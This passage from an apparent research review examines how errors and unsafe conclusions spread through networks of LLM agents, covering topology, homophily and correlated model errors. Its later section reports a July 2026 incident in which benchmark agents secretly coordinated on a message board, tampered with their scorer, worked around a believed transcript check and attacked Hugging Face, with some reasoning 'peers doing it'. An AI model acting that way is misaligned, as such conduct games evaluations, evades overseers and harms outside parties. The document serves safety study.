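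Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had six agents running newer models discuss 1,317 factual questions for five rounds while an attacker planted false claims. The main set-up used two agents each from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. About 9.1% of claims were false in a ring, 12.6% in a complete graph and 13.9% in a scale-free network (one with hubs). Accuracy fell in the same order, from 84.2% to 80.8% to 79.5%.

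The network with hubs must have had fewer links and a lower $\lambda_1$ than the complete graph, which has every possible link. If every link carried the same exposure, false claims should have multiplied more slowly in the network with hubs, but Jamshidi found that they multiplied faster. Jamshidi's explanation is that hubs pass unsupported claims to large parts of the network. That would fit the other evidence on mistaken hubs, but Jamshidi doesn't report how the network was wired or which of its agents the attacker compromised.

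Some of the study's numbers also look inconsistent. Jamshidi reports cascades of up to 7.6 in a set-up with six agents, which is impossible if a cascade counts distinct agents. The reproduction number, which estimates how many further false claims each false claim causes, is 0.34 for attack-free runs in one place and 0.04 in another. These results only weakly support any ranking of topologies.

The ranking of topologies can also depend on the task. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often teams completed harmful requests. Complete graphs had the lowest rate of any team on one benchmark, but on another their rate was higher than that of stars, and chains had the highest. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also studied how topology affects a team's safety under attack, and Niu and colleagues cite it as evidence that connectivity affects vulnerability.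 However, an attacker's messages may spread differently from honest mistakes.

### Does each extra link carry as much?

Whether assortativity affects the invasion factor depends partly on whether links keep their strength as agents gain contacts. Two of these studies contain enough data to check this roughly, though neither does so.

Xie and colleagues fitted their model to the codeword test with five agents to estimate $\beta$, the chance that an error passes along a given link in one round. It was 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a complete graph. Since $\lambda_1$ is 2 in the star and 4 in the complete graph, $\beta\lambda_1$ rose only from 1.34 to 1.48, whereas it would have doubled if $\beta$ had been the same in both graphs.

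Jamshidi gives a reproduction number of 0.86 for the ring, where each agent has two contacts, and 1.13 for the complete graph, where each has five. The extra contacts would have raised the number to 2.15 if each link had kept its strength, and would have left it at 0.86 if each agent's total link strength had been strictly fixed.

Both sets of results fall between the two extremes and closer to a fixed budget, possibly because agents give each message less weight when they receive many. The evidence is only suggestive, because Xie and colleagues fitted their values to five rounds of 20 trials and Jamshidi's data have the problems described above. If the pattern holds, assortative rewiring would speed up the spread of errors less than $q\tau\lambda_1$ predicts.

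### What would a test of assortativity need?

None of the four experiments with detailed results varies $r$ while keeping each agent's degree fixed:

| Experiment | What changed | $r$ | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Contacts per agent: 2, 4 or 5 | Undefined throughout | Density, path length, clustering |
| Shen and colleagues | Links removed at random | Not reported; undefined at one end | Density, path length, degrees |
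| Xie and colleagues | Chain, star or complete graph | −1 for two-way stars; undefined for one-way chains and complete graphs | Density, centralization and, in the framework tests, the software |
| Jamshidi | Ring, complete graph or network with hubs | Undefined for two; not reported for the third | Density, presence of hubs |

A better test would swap links at fixed degrees and follow the error for long enough. Swaps don't change the number of one-hop or two-hop walks. If the error starts with a random agent and each exposure has the same chance of success, the average number of adoptions in the first step is therefore the same at every $r$. The second-step average can differ only if the swaps change how often two of an agent's contacts are linked to each other or share another contact, because their chances of converting the same agent then overlap. A version of Niu and colleagues' experiment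 that stopped after one step could not detect any effect of assortativity.

The choice of outcome measure also matters. Jamshidi's reproduction number averages the total link strength over all agents. If all links are equally strong, it depends only on the number of links, so it would be the same in an assortative and a disassortative network with the same degrees.

In a small team, the effect may be too small to measure. Suppose the error starts with a random member of the seven-agent tree and each exposed agent adopts it with probability 1/3. It spreads to 0.850 other agents on average, compared with 0.864 after the swap that raises $r$ from −0.86 to −0.45. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 100,000 runs of each design. Larger networks would make better tests, because errors can spread over more steps and small differences in growth can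 compound.

Fixing the degrees would still not completely isolate the effect of $r$. Xulvi-Brunet and Sokolov found that paths get longer as $r$ rises, and *Spectral graph analysis of modularity and assortativity* (2010) reports simulations in which raising $r$ by swaps made networks divide more clearly into communities. Researchers could control for both by generating many networks at each value of $r$ and comparing those with similar path lengths and community structure.

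## Does linking similar agents contain a shared mistake?

Rewiring a network to raise $r$ also tends to divide it into communities, which can stop an error from spreading. A developer could create communities deliberately by linking each agent mainly to others with the same model, persona or threshold. This is homophily rather than degree assortativity, and it can have an effect even if every agent has the same number of contacts. It can protect one group of agents from another group's mistake. But agents of the same kind tend to make the same mistakes, so a whole group may be wrong before its members exchange any messages.

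### Keeping another group's error out

Suppose a network contains two groups, and a share $h$ of each agent's links stay within its own group. If one group is entirely wrong and the other entirely correct, a share $1-h$ of each correct agent's contacts are wrong. The agent keeps its answer as long as $1-h$ is below its threshold for switching. With $h = 0.8$ and a threshold of 0.5, only 20% of its contacts are wrong, so it keeps its answer.

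The same links also keep the error from being corrected. An agent in the wrong group sees that 80% of its contacts agree with it, so corrections from the other group don't persuade it. The network stays split and never reaches a consensus, right or wrong.

This simple rule assumes that every agent has exactly the average share of outside links. Suppose instead that each agent has ten contacts, and each link has an independent 20% chance of leading to the wrong group. About 3% of the agents in the right group then have at least five wrong contacts and adopt the error, which leads a few others to adopt it too. If agents never change back, Gleeson's method for networks with communities predicts that about 5% of the right group will end up with the error in a very large network. With 25% outside links, the same method predicts that the error will spread to the whole group, although any share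 of outside links below 50% would be safe under the simple rule.

### Partial separation can help an error start

Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion*, simulated this kind of leak between two equal communities. Their 131,056 agents had 20 contacts on average and a threshold of 0.4, and never changed back. All the seeds were in one community. When 17% of the population started with the opinion, which is about a third of the first community, the outcome depended on how many links ran between the communities:

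- With few such links, the opinion took over the first community but not the second.
- With many, the seeds' influence was spread so thinly that the opinion didn't even take over the first.
- In between, it reached everyone.

A global cascade needed the fewest seeds when about 22% of links ran between the communities. Even after the whole first community had adopted the opinion, an average agent in the second saw it in only 22% of its contacts, well below the 40% threshold. But agents with unusually many outside links can adopt first and then help to tip the others, so the opinion can spread even where the simple rule would predict containment.

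Placing all the seeds in one community is a suitable way to represent an error that comes from a shared model. If copies of that model mostly read each other, the error can build up among them before it spreads to the rest. This pattern held only for thresholds up to about 0.5. At higher thresholds, more links between the communities made a global cascade easier, which is consistent with the simple rule.

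In *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion*, Peng, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2019) found that information spread fastest at an intermediate level of separation between groups, which varied with the number of seeds and the size of the cascade. A team that stops talking after a few rounds might therefore be most exposed to a shared mistake at a different level of separation than a team that talks until no agent changes its answer.

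### Grouping agents by threshold

Linking agents with similar thresholds can start a cascade that random linking would prevent. Suppose every agent in a very large network has three contacts. Half the agents adopt an error after hearing it from one contact, and the other half need to hear it from two. Dodds and Payne's calculation then applies with $r$ replaced by $a$, Newman's coefficient for attributes, applied here to thresholds. Each new adopter converts $1+a$ others on average, so a single error can spread globally whenever $a$ is above zero.

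Degree assortativity has no role here because every agent has the same degree. Since thresholds differ between models, grouping agents by model can also group them by threshold. A cluster of easily persuaded copies of one model could then spread an error that would die out if those copies were scattered among agents that are harder to persuade.

### Homophily slows correction

Agents that express degrees of belief can move gradually instead of switching sides all at once. For this case, Golub and Jackson (2012), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, worked out how much homophily delays consensus. They used the DeGroot averaging model. With two equal groups, the gap between the groups' average beliefs shrinks each round by a factor of

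$$H = 2h - 1.$$

At $h$ = 0.8, 60% of the gap remains after one round and 36% after two. A large network of $n$ agents comes close to consensus after roughly $\ln n / \ln(1/H)$ rounds. Golub and Jackson proved this estimate accurate to within a factor of two. For 1,000 agents, it gives about 14 rounds at $h$ = 0.8, 31 at $h$ = 0.9 and 66 at $h$ = 0.95.

Adding links doesn't help if the share of outside links stays the same. Golub and Jackson's *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (2008) gives the example of an agent with nine contacts of its own type and one of another. If the agent doubles its contacts to eighteen and two, outsiders still supply only 10% of what it hears.

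By contrast, when a single contact is enough to pass on an error, more links speed up its spread, and homophily has no effect on the average time it takes to spread. Separating agents by model would therefore do little against the kind of error that Niu and colleagues' invasion factor describes, as long as both groups are equally easy to persuade.

Slow correction can also turn a right vote into a wrong one. Golub and Jackson describe a society in which the majority group happens to hold most of the misleading evidence. For example, suppose 60 agents run model A and 40 run model B, and every agent has the same large number of contacts. All the B agents and 24 of the A agents start out right, so an immediate vote would be right by 64 to 36. Suppose also that 4% of the A agents' links lead to B agents, so 6% of the B agents' links lead to A agents.

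After one round of averaging, each A agent gives the right answer a weight of about 0.42. All 60 A agents now vote for the wrong answer, so the team decides wrongly by 60 to 40. The decision stays wrong until the sixth round, when enough of the B agents' evidence has reached the A agents. With twice as many links between the groups, the vote would be right again in the third round. Homophily here creates a wrong majority that wasn't there at the start, even though the agents would eventually agree on the right answer.

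### When a group is wrong before anyone speaks

So far, the error has come from somewhere specific, such as one group's evidence. Identical models can also make the same mistake independently of each other. The table shows how much this matters for five agents that are each wrong 20% of the time:

| How the agents' errors are related | Majority wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.8% | 0.03% |
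| Identical on half of the questions, independent on the rest | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Always identical | 20% | 20% |

The five agents almost never start with a wrong consensus if their errors are independent, but they do on one question in five if their errors are identical. No choice of links can prevent this, because the agents already share the mistake before they communicate.

Real models are often close to the bottom row when they receive the same prompt. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) had each of seven open-weight models label every text ten times. The tasks were to detect sarcasm, answer yes-or-no common-sense questions, and judge whether a statement was positive or negative. Five of the seven gave the same label all ten times for more than 92% of the texts in every task.

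Consistency is harmful only when the answer is wrong, as it often was on the sarcasm task. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same label every time to 98% of the texts, although that label was right for at most about 54% of all the texts. Ten copies of it would therefore have agreed on the wrong label for at least 44% of the texts.

Different models can share such a bias. Gemma 3 27B, from another company, gave that same label every time to 92% of the texts, so both models must have been consistently wrong together on at least 35% of them. This is an extreme case, because short texts often contain too little information to identify sarcasm. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader study of more than 350 models, *Correlated errors in large language models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025). That study found that models agree on the same wrong answer far more often than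 expected by chance, and that the more accurate models do so most.

Using two models can still help if their errors differ enough. Suppose a team has five copies each of models A and B. Assume that copies of the same model always err together, that each model is wrong on 20% of questions, and that the two models err independently. Both models are then wrong on 4% of questions, and exactly one is wrong on 32%. If each group keeps its answer, the team reaches a wrong consensus on 4%, compared with 20% for ten copies of one model. If half of A's errors were also B's errors, the team would reach a wrong consensus on 10%.

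The benefit comes from the 32% of questions that visibly split the team, because a person or another tool can then check the answer. Discussion can remove this warning. If the agents talk until one side wins, and each side is equally likely to win, half of these splits (16% of all questions) end in a wrong consensus. That raises the total chance of a wrong consensus from 4% to 20%, the same as with a single model. Homophily helps by preserving the disagreement, but only if the groups differ in ways that affect their errors and someone acts on the split.

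### Are agents more easily persuaded by their own kind?

Laustsen and colleagues also measured persuasion directly. A model labelled a text and explained its choice. It then saw an opposing label and explanation from one other agent and chose again. The influence score runs from 0, if the other agent has no effect, to 1, if the model always changes its mind. For the four largest models they tested, the scores were as follows:

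| Model being persuaded | Task | Peer running the same model | Average over peers running other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Sarcasm | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| | Common sense | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| | Sentiment | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Sarcasm | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| | Common sense | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| | Sentiment | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Sarcasm | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| | Common sense | 0.76 | 0.78 |
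| | Sentiment | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Sarcasm | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| | Common sense | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| | Sentiment | 0.54 | 0.46 |

GPT-OSS was 17% to 79% less susceptible to other models than to its own copies, while Llama was 13% to 27% more susceptible. Linking agents that run the same model would therefore make Llama agents more stable and GPT-OSS agents less stable, so neither homophily nor diversity is safer in general.

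Some of the difference between the columns may come from the texts rather than from the peers. Two copies of a model could disagree only on texts that the model labelled inconsistently, but different models could also disagree on texts that each labelled the same way every time.

Persuasion depended more on which model was being persuaded than on which was persuading it. The models with the most consistent answers tended to be the easiest to persuade. A copy that gives the same wrong answer ten times in a row may still drop it if another agent on the team objects just once.

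Copies that share a mistake rarely raise that objection. In the sarcasm task, models almost never changed their answer when the other agent gave the same label, so discussion between copies would probably not correct a shared error. Pairs running different models also classified texts better after their exchange than pairs running the same model. The limited choice of texts for same-model pairs may have contributed to this difference too.

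### How much agreement comes from discussion?

Agents in a group may agree because they influenced each other or because each would have reached the same answer anyway. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, distinguishes these cases by starting groups of agents at different average opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. If the final average rises one for one with the starting average, the agents are averaging each other's views. If the groups end at the same value wherever they start, that value comes from the underlying model.

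One test asked what percentage of Earth's surface is covered by water, which is about 71. Qwen3.7 Max groups ended up near 71 whether their starting average was 15 or 90. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash groups stayed close to their starting average, so a group that started out wrong remained wrong. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 groups moved about 46 points towards disagreement, while Gemini groups hardly moved. On debatable topics such as remote work, groups of every model tested averaged their members' views.

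The model's tendency to favour its own answer helped here because that answer was right, but the same tendency would lead copies with a shared misconception to the same mistake, however the developer linked them. Linking similar agents can contain an error that agents pick up from each other, but not one that each agent would reach alone.

Yang also tested containment more directly, with one community starting with low opinions and the other with high ones. Agents without special instructions moved closer together, leaving 38% to 55% of the original gap. Agents prompted to show confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that fits their existing views, kept the full gap. This held for all five models. The links between the communities carried enough influence to narrow the gap unless the agents resisted that influence.

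The pairwise persuasion scores from Laustsen and colleagues may not predict what groups do. Yang measured how far each model moved towards a single neighbour's opinion and found that DeepSeek moved furthest and Claude least. In written discussions among six agents, the order reversed, and Claude groups converged while DeepSeek groups stayed divided. How far an agent moved when it faced a whole group of written opinions did predict convergence.

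### Different personas, same model

Fadel and colleagues ran the same agents in groups and alone to measure the effect of discussion. Each group had 25 agents, all running the same small model, with different starting opinions and eight roles among them, such as nurse, accountant and factory worker. The groups discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. In the solo version, each agent reread only its own previous answer.

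| Condition | Variance of opinions after ten rounds (0.573 at the start) | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.324 | 44% |
| Small-world network (neighbours on a ring, with a few shortcuts) | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two blocks | 0.097 | 82% |
| Fully connected | 0.075 | 86% |

Groups ended with less varied opinions than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 runs, so discussion clearly added to the loss of variety. But the averages in the table imply that 50% to 61% of the fall in variance would have happened without discussion. In 53 runs, every agent that took a side ended on the same one. These topics have no right answer, so the experiment shows a loss of independence rather than the spread of an error. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) shows that interaction can also create biases that the individual models lack.

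In the two-block network, about four in five links stayed within a block, as in the example with $h$ = 0.8, but the blocks ended with significantly different opinions in only one of 36 runs. Block membership was unrelated to opinion or role, so this does not test whether separate blocks can stop an error from spreading from one to the other. The result suggests that grouping copies of one model into separate blocks gives them little independence if both blocks start with the same mix of views.

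The personas did little to make the agents independent either. After ten rounds, a program trained to guess an agent's role from its text was right 17.8% of the time, against 16% by chance, so linking agents by persona would group them by a label that hardly affected what they wrote. Instructing agents to reason from their roles raised the program's accuracy to 74%, but the runs in which roles became more recognizable did not clearly keep more diversity.

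Links can also change agents' personas. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, scored how masculine or feminine each Chirper.ai agent's language was every week for a year. Agents tended to follow others with similar scores, and they also became more like the agents they followed, so some of the similarity between linked agents came from being linked.

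### Separating agents by opinion

In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) set the level of homophily directly. They had 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. At the start, 50%, 30% or 10% of the agents strongly agreed and the rest strongly disagreed. They used one network and ten runs for each level of homophily.

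With Llama 3.2 3B, a 10% minority drew most of the population towards agreement when links ran almost entirely between the two camps, but the original majority stayed dominant when links stayed within them. Gemma 3 4B agents hardly changed their opinions at any level of homophily until they also learned how opinions were distributed among their contacts. Even then, the 10% minority grew substantially only when links ran between the camps.

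These results fit the containment argument, but the minority agents' position in the network changed along with homophily. If every link joins a minority agent to a majority agent, the ten minority agents have nine times as many links on average as the other 90, which makes them hubs, and majority agents hear only from them. Their success may therefore owe as much to their position as to the lack of homophily. Llama also leaned towards agreement when the two camps were equal in size, so an opinion the model did not favour might have spread less.

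Agents that choose their own contacts can create this separation themselves. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (2025; later version in *Nature Communications*, 2026), Piao, Lu and colleagues let thousands of agents, most of them running ChatGPT, discuss American politics and decide whom to talk to. The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 0.4% after the discussion of gun control and to 5.1% after the discussion of abortion. By the end, 48.5% to 88.3% of interactions were between agents in the same camp, depending on the topic.

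The agents at first drifted to the left, which Piao and colleagues traced to the model's bias. After they made each agent check that its messages matched its stated opinion, the two camps became about equal in size, but the population still polarized. They also found that contact with opponents could push agents further apart. Yang found no such reaction in five newer models, which either moved towards an opposing neighbour or ignored it. The models and tasks differ too much to tell which result would hold for a working team.

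This kind of polarization prevents the whole population from agreeing on a wrong conclusion, but it leaves each camp with whatever mistake its members share. Once the camps had formed, directly changing the links between agents did little to reduce polarization. Encouraging individual agents to seek out and consider other views worked better.

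## Do unsafe conclusions spread in the same way as factual errors?

Hearing other views can help an agent drop a false answer, because another agent may have better evidence. It may help less with an unsafe conclusion, such as "this rule may be ignored", because an agent can reach that conclusion with all its facts right, and acting on it may help the agent finish its task. Both differences could affect how many others an agent must see accept the conclusion before it does too, and whether it later changes its mind.

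### How a benefit to the task changes the threshold

Some unsafe conclusions are easy to check. Xie and colleagues count a departure from explicit instructions as an error, and any agent that has the instructions can spot one. But an agent may knowingly keep breaking a rule because doing so works.

In the conformity formula of De Marzo and colleagues, an agent with bias $h$ towards an option has its tipping point when a fraction $(1-h)/2$ of the group holds that option. Good evidence against a false answer should make $h$ negative and raise the tipping point, while an unsafe conclusion that helps with the task should have a positive $h$ and a lower tipping point. At $h = 0.8$ the tipping point is only 10% of the group, and above $h = 1$ the agent tips even if no other agent has adopted the conclusion. These values are illustrative, since the experiments behind the formula did not test rule-breaking.

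If adopting an unsafe conclusion offered a large enough benefit, contact with a single adopter could lead any agent to adopt it, so assortativity would not matter in a connected network. If agents adopt the conclusion without seeing anyone else do so, they can all reach it without a cascade.

Reversing an unsafe conclusion may also be harder, because there may be no fact that settles the matter. De Marzo and colleagues tested how long outside influence lasts on questions of opinion by adding stubborn agents to groups of 50 and later removing them. On gender self-identification versus biological sex classification, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to the other side, and it stayed there after they left. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, the group returned to its original position after the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

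The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so only the new majority kept the first group where it was. De Marzo and colleagues call such a state misaligned because it goes against the group's leaning, but going against that leaning doesn't make the state unsafe. An unsafe conclusion can also lead to actions that nobody can undo, even if every agent later abandons it.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

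In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many worked together on ways to trick or tamper with the program that scored their answers. About 700 also took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

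The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI released its own 37-page analysis the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). About 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

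The idea of cheating didn't need to spread from one agent to another. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task. These agents often began looking for ways to cheat before they had contacted any other agent, which means their threshold for adopting the idea was zero. Many of them found the board through this search.

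The attack on Hugging Face looks more like a cascade. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, describes it as an offshoot of the cheating. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's systems, and another reproduced the result and posted it on the board. Participation among agents on the board then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

There are two explanations for this rise, and the published figures cannot separate them. Agents may have joined because they saw others joining, as a threshold model assumes, or because they all read the same news that the attack worked. METR used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

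| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most of these agents expected the attack to help with their task, and far fewer mentioned other agents. The investigators didn't check the classifications in detail, and agents may not state every influence on them. One agent that did mention its peers noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

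The 90% figure also covers only 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, most likely because they were already interested in cheating. It doesn't show how many of the tens of thousands of other agents would have joined.

Some agents had much more influence than others. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received assignments that originated with this coordinator. The coordinator was not a main organizer of the attack, however, so the agent with the most influence over one project did not necessarily lead the next.

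### Mistakes on the same message board

The agents also made ordinary factual errors, which fared differently depending on whether anyone could check them. For example, one agent predicted when the computing environments would next restart, and other agents quickly rejected the prediction after it failed.

Another mistake lasted throughout the investigation period. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them if it found signs of cheating, and much of the group's work went into getting around this check. OpenAI had no such check, but agents couldn't learn from the result of a submission because each could submit only once and its run then ended.

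The decision to attack Hugging Face persisted for a different reason. The investigators checked 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood what they were doing. Agents often stated that their behaviour was unintended, and none concluded that the attack was part of the task. More evidence probably would not have corrected them, since they already knew the behaviour was unintended.

### Which agents objected?

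METR describes one agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's running systems because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had gained. Such concerns rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

A single objection could still stop a plan. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. Under a threshold rule, one dissenting contact among many would have had little effect. This objection was decisive because the first agent had asked for consent and treated any veto as final. METR thinks the objecting agent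 probably took part in the attack itself, which suggests that an agent can accept one unsafe action and reject another.

The veto system worked less well when agents didn't wait for an answer. One announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. A single agent could also press another to go ahead rather than stop. One agent had promised to take part in an experiment likely to ruin its own score, then tried to delay. After another agent argued that the results would "save hundreds", it decided to honour its promise, though METR didn't confirm that it followed through.

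The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts behind these findings. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the behaviour look more innocent than it was. OpenAI also chose the dates covered and redacted some details, though METR says the redactions it didn't flag were unimportant to its conclusions.

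### Warnings about risky instructions on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook sometimes warn each other. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from a dataset covering 14,490 agents. They classified 7,173 posts (18.4%) as likely to prompt action. Comments on these posts were more likely than comments on other posts to contain warnings, and slightly less likely to contain approval.

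The software counted a post as containing instructions if it included even one keyword such as "run", "should" or "how to". A post saying that everyone should read more poetry would count, so the 18.4% measures how common instructions are rather than how common unsafe ones are. The software also identified warnings by keywords such as "risky". This could partly explain the result if posts with instructions are more often about technical subjects, where such words are common.

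The data contain so few comments that at least 85% of the posts had none. Manik and Wang also had no information on whether any agent carried out an instruction. Their data therefore cannot show that warnings stopped unsafe behaviour, or that unsafe behaviour spread where nobody objected.

A much larger dataset suggests that objections were rare. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had a downvote. In their analysis of arguments, 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they replied to, and conflict made up 0.01% of relations between messages. Leaked access keys and discussions of attacks stayed on the site. These findings are compatible with Manik and Wang's, because warnings can be more common under posts with instructions than under other posts and still be very rare.

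Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that agents ignored the platform's advice, for example to upvote good posts, until it became a step in their checklist. Limits enforced by software changed their behaviour immediately. These limits don't depend on one agent persuading another, so they should work the same way whatever the network's assortativity.

### What do word conventions say about unsafe behaviour?

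Experiments with conventions have measured more precisely how a group can settle on a choice its members would not make alone. Flint et al. (*PNAS*, 2026) ran the naming game with the 11 word pairs and four language models that Passaro and colleagues later reused, but paired agents at random from the whole group.

In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the preference agents started with, sometimes created a new one, and sometimes reversed it. For one word pair, individual Llama agents leaned towards one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other. When choosing between "her" and "his", agents from all four models had nearly the same initial preference, yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

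Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. In small groups, a few chance matches early on could decide which word won. As groups grew, one word won more often, until it won every run that reached consensus. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A safety test on one agent, or on a few runs of a small team, could therefore miss what a large group would do.

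How far this applies to unsafe behaviour depends on whether the behaviour benefits an agent only when other agents do the same. In the naming game, an agent that uses a new word alone loses points. But an agent that cheats on its own task can benefit even if no other agent cheats.

The closest parallel in the OpenAI incident is a harmless convention, the personal mailboxes that agents set up on the message board. The first mailbox never received a message. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea and told others how to use it, and the practice eventually spread. The attack on Hugging Face falls somewhere in between. An agent could benefit from others' discoveries without helping, but dividing the work made the attack more effective as more agents joined.

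*Indirect tipping*, a September 2026 paper by Flint and colleagues, examines how committed agents can overturn a convention. According to Passaro and colleagues, it shows that when there are more than two conventions, a group can move from one to another indirectly, which changes how difficult an attack is. Unsafe behaviour might spread in a similar way. A group that would reject "ignore the rules" might first accept "impossible tasks are an exception" and then widen the exception. Experiments with interchangeable words cannot show whether language models would take those steps, because none of the words breaks a rule or causes harm.

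### What would the communication graph have to show?

None of these cases is evidence for or against an effect of assortativity. In Flint and colleagues' experiments, any agent can meet any other, and in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, every agent sees all the others, so $r$ is undefined in both. Moltbook's reply networks have a negative $r$, but neither study of the platform traces an unsafe instruction from one agent to the next.

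For the OpenAI incident, METR published totals, timelines and one partly traced chain of influence, but no graph of which agents read whose messages. Any agent on the board could in principle read every message, so if a link means that one agent could read another's messages, the graph is complete and $r$ is again undefined.

Agents must have read selectively, because the list of top-level messages had reached 14 megabytes by the second evening. Of the roughly 63,000 text messages that METR could categorize, it identified 24,778 as addressed to particular agents, and it suspects the true number is much higher. A graph of what agents actually read could therefore be assortative or disassortative.

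The investigators linked many messages to their writers and readers, but calculating $r$ from these links could be misleading. They recorded only the five most important messages written and the ten most important read in each section of a transcript. This limit removes more links from the busiest agents, much as the cap of 100 comments per post did in one of the Moltbook studies.

A useful record would include every message an agent read and when, so that researchers could count how many of its contacts had already joined the attack. They could then compare agents that had read the same news but seen different numbers of participants. Running the same agents alone, with the same news and no sign of what others were doing, would show how many would have joined anyway.

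Even a complete record would describe only one network, so it could not show what changing $r$ would do. Recreating a real attack on rewired networks would be dangerous, but researchers could use a harmless test environment to measure how agents respond when their contacts break rules, then use those responses in simulations.
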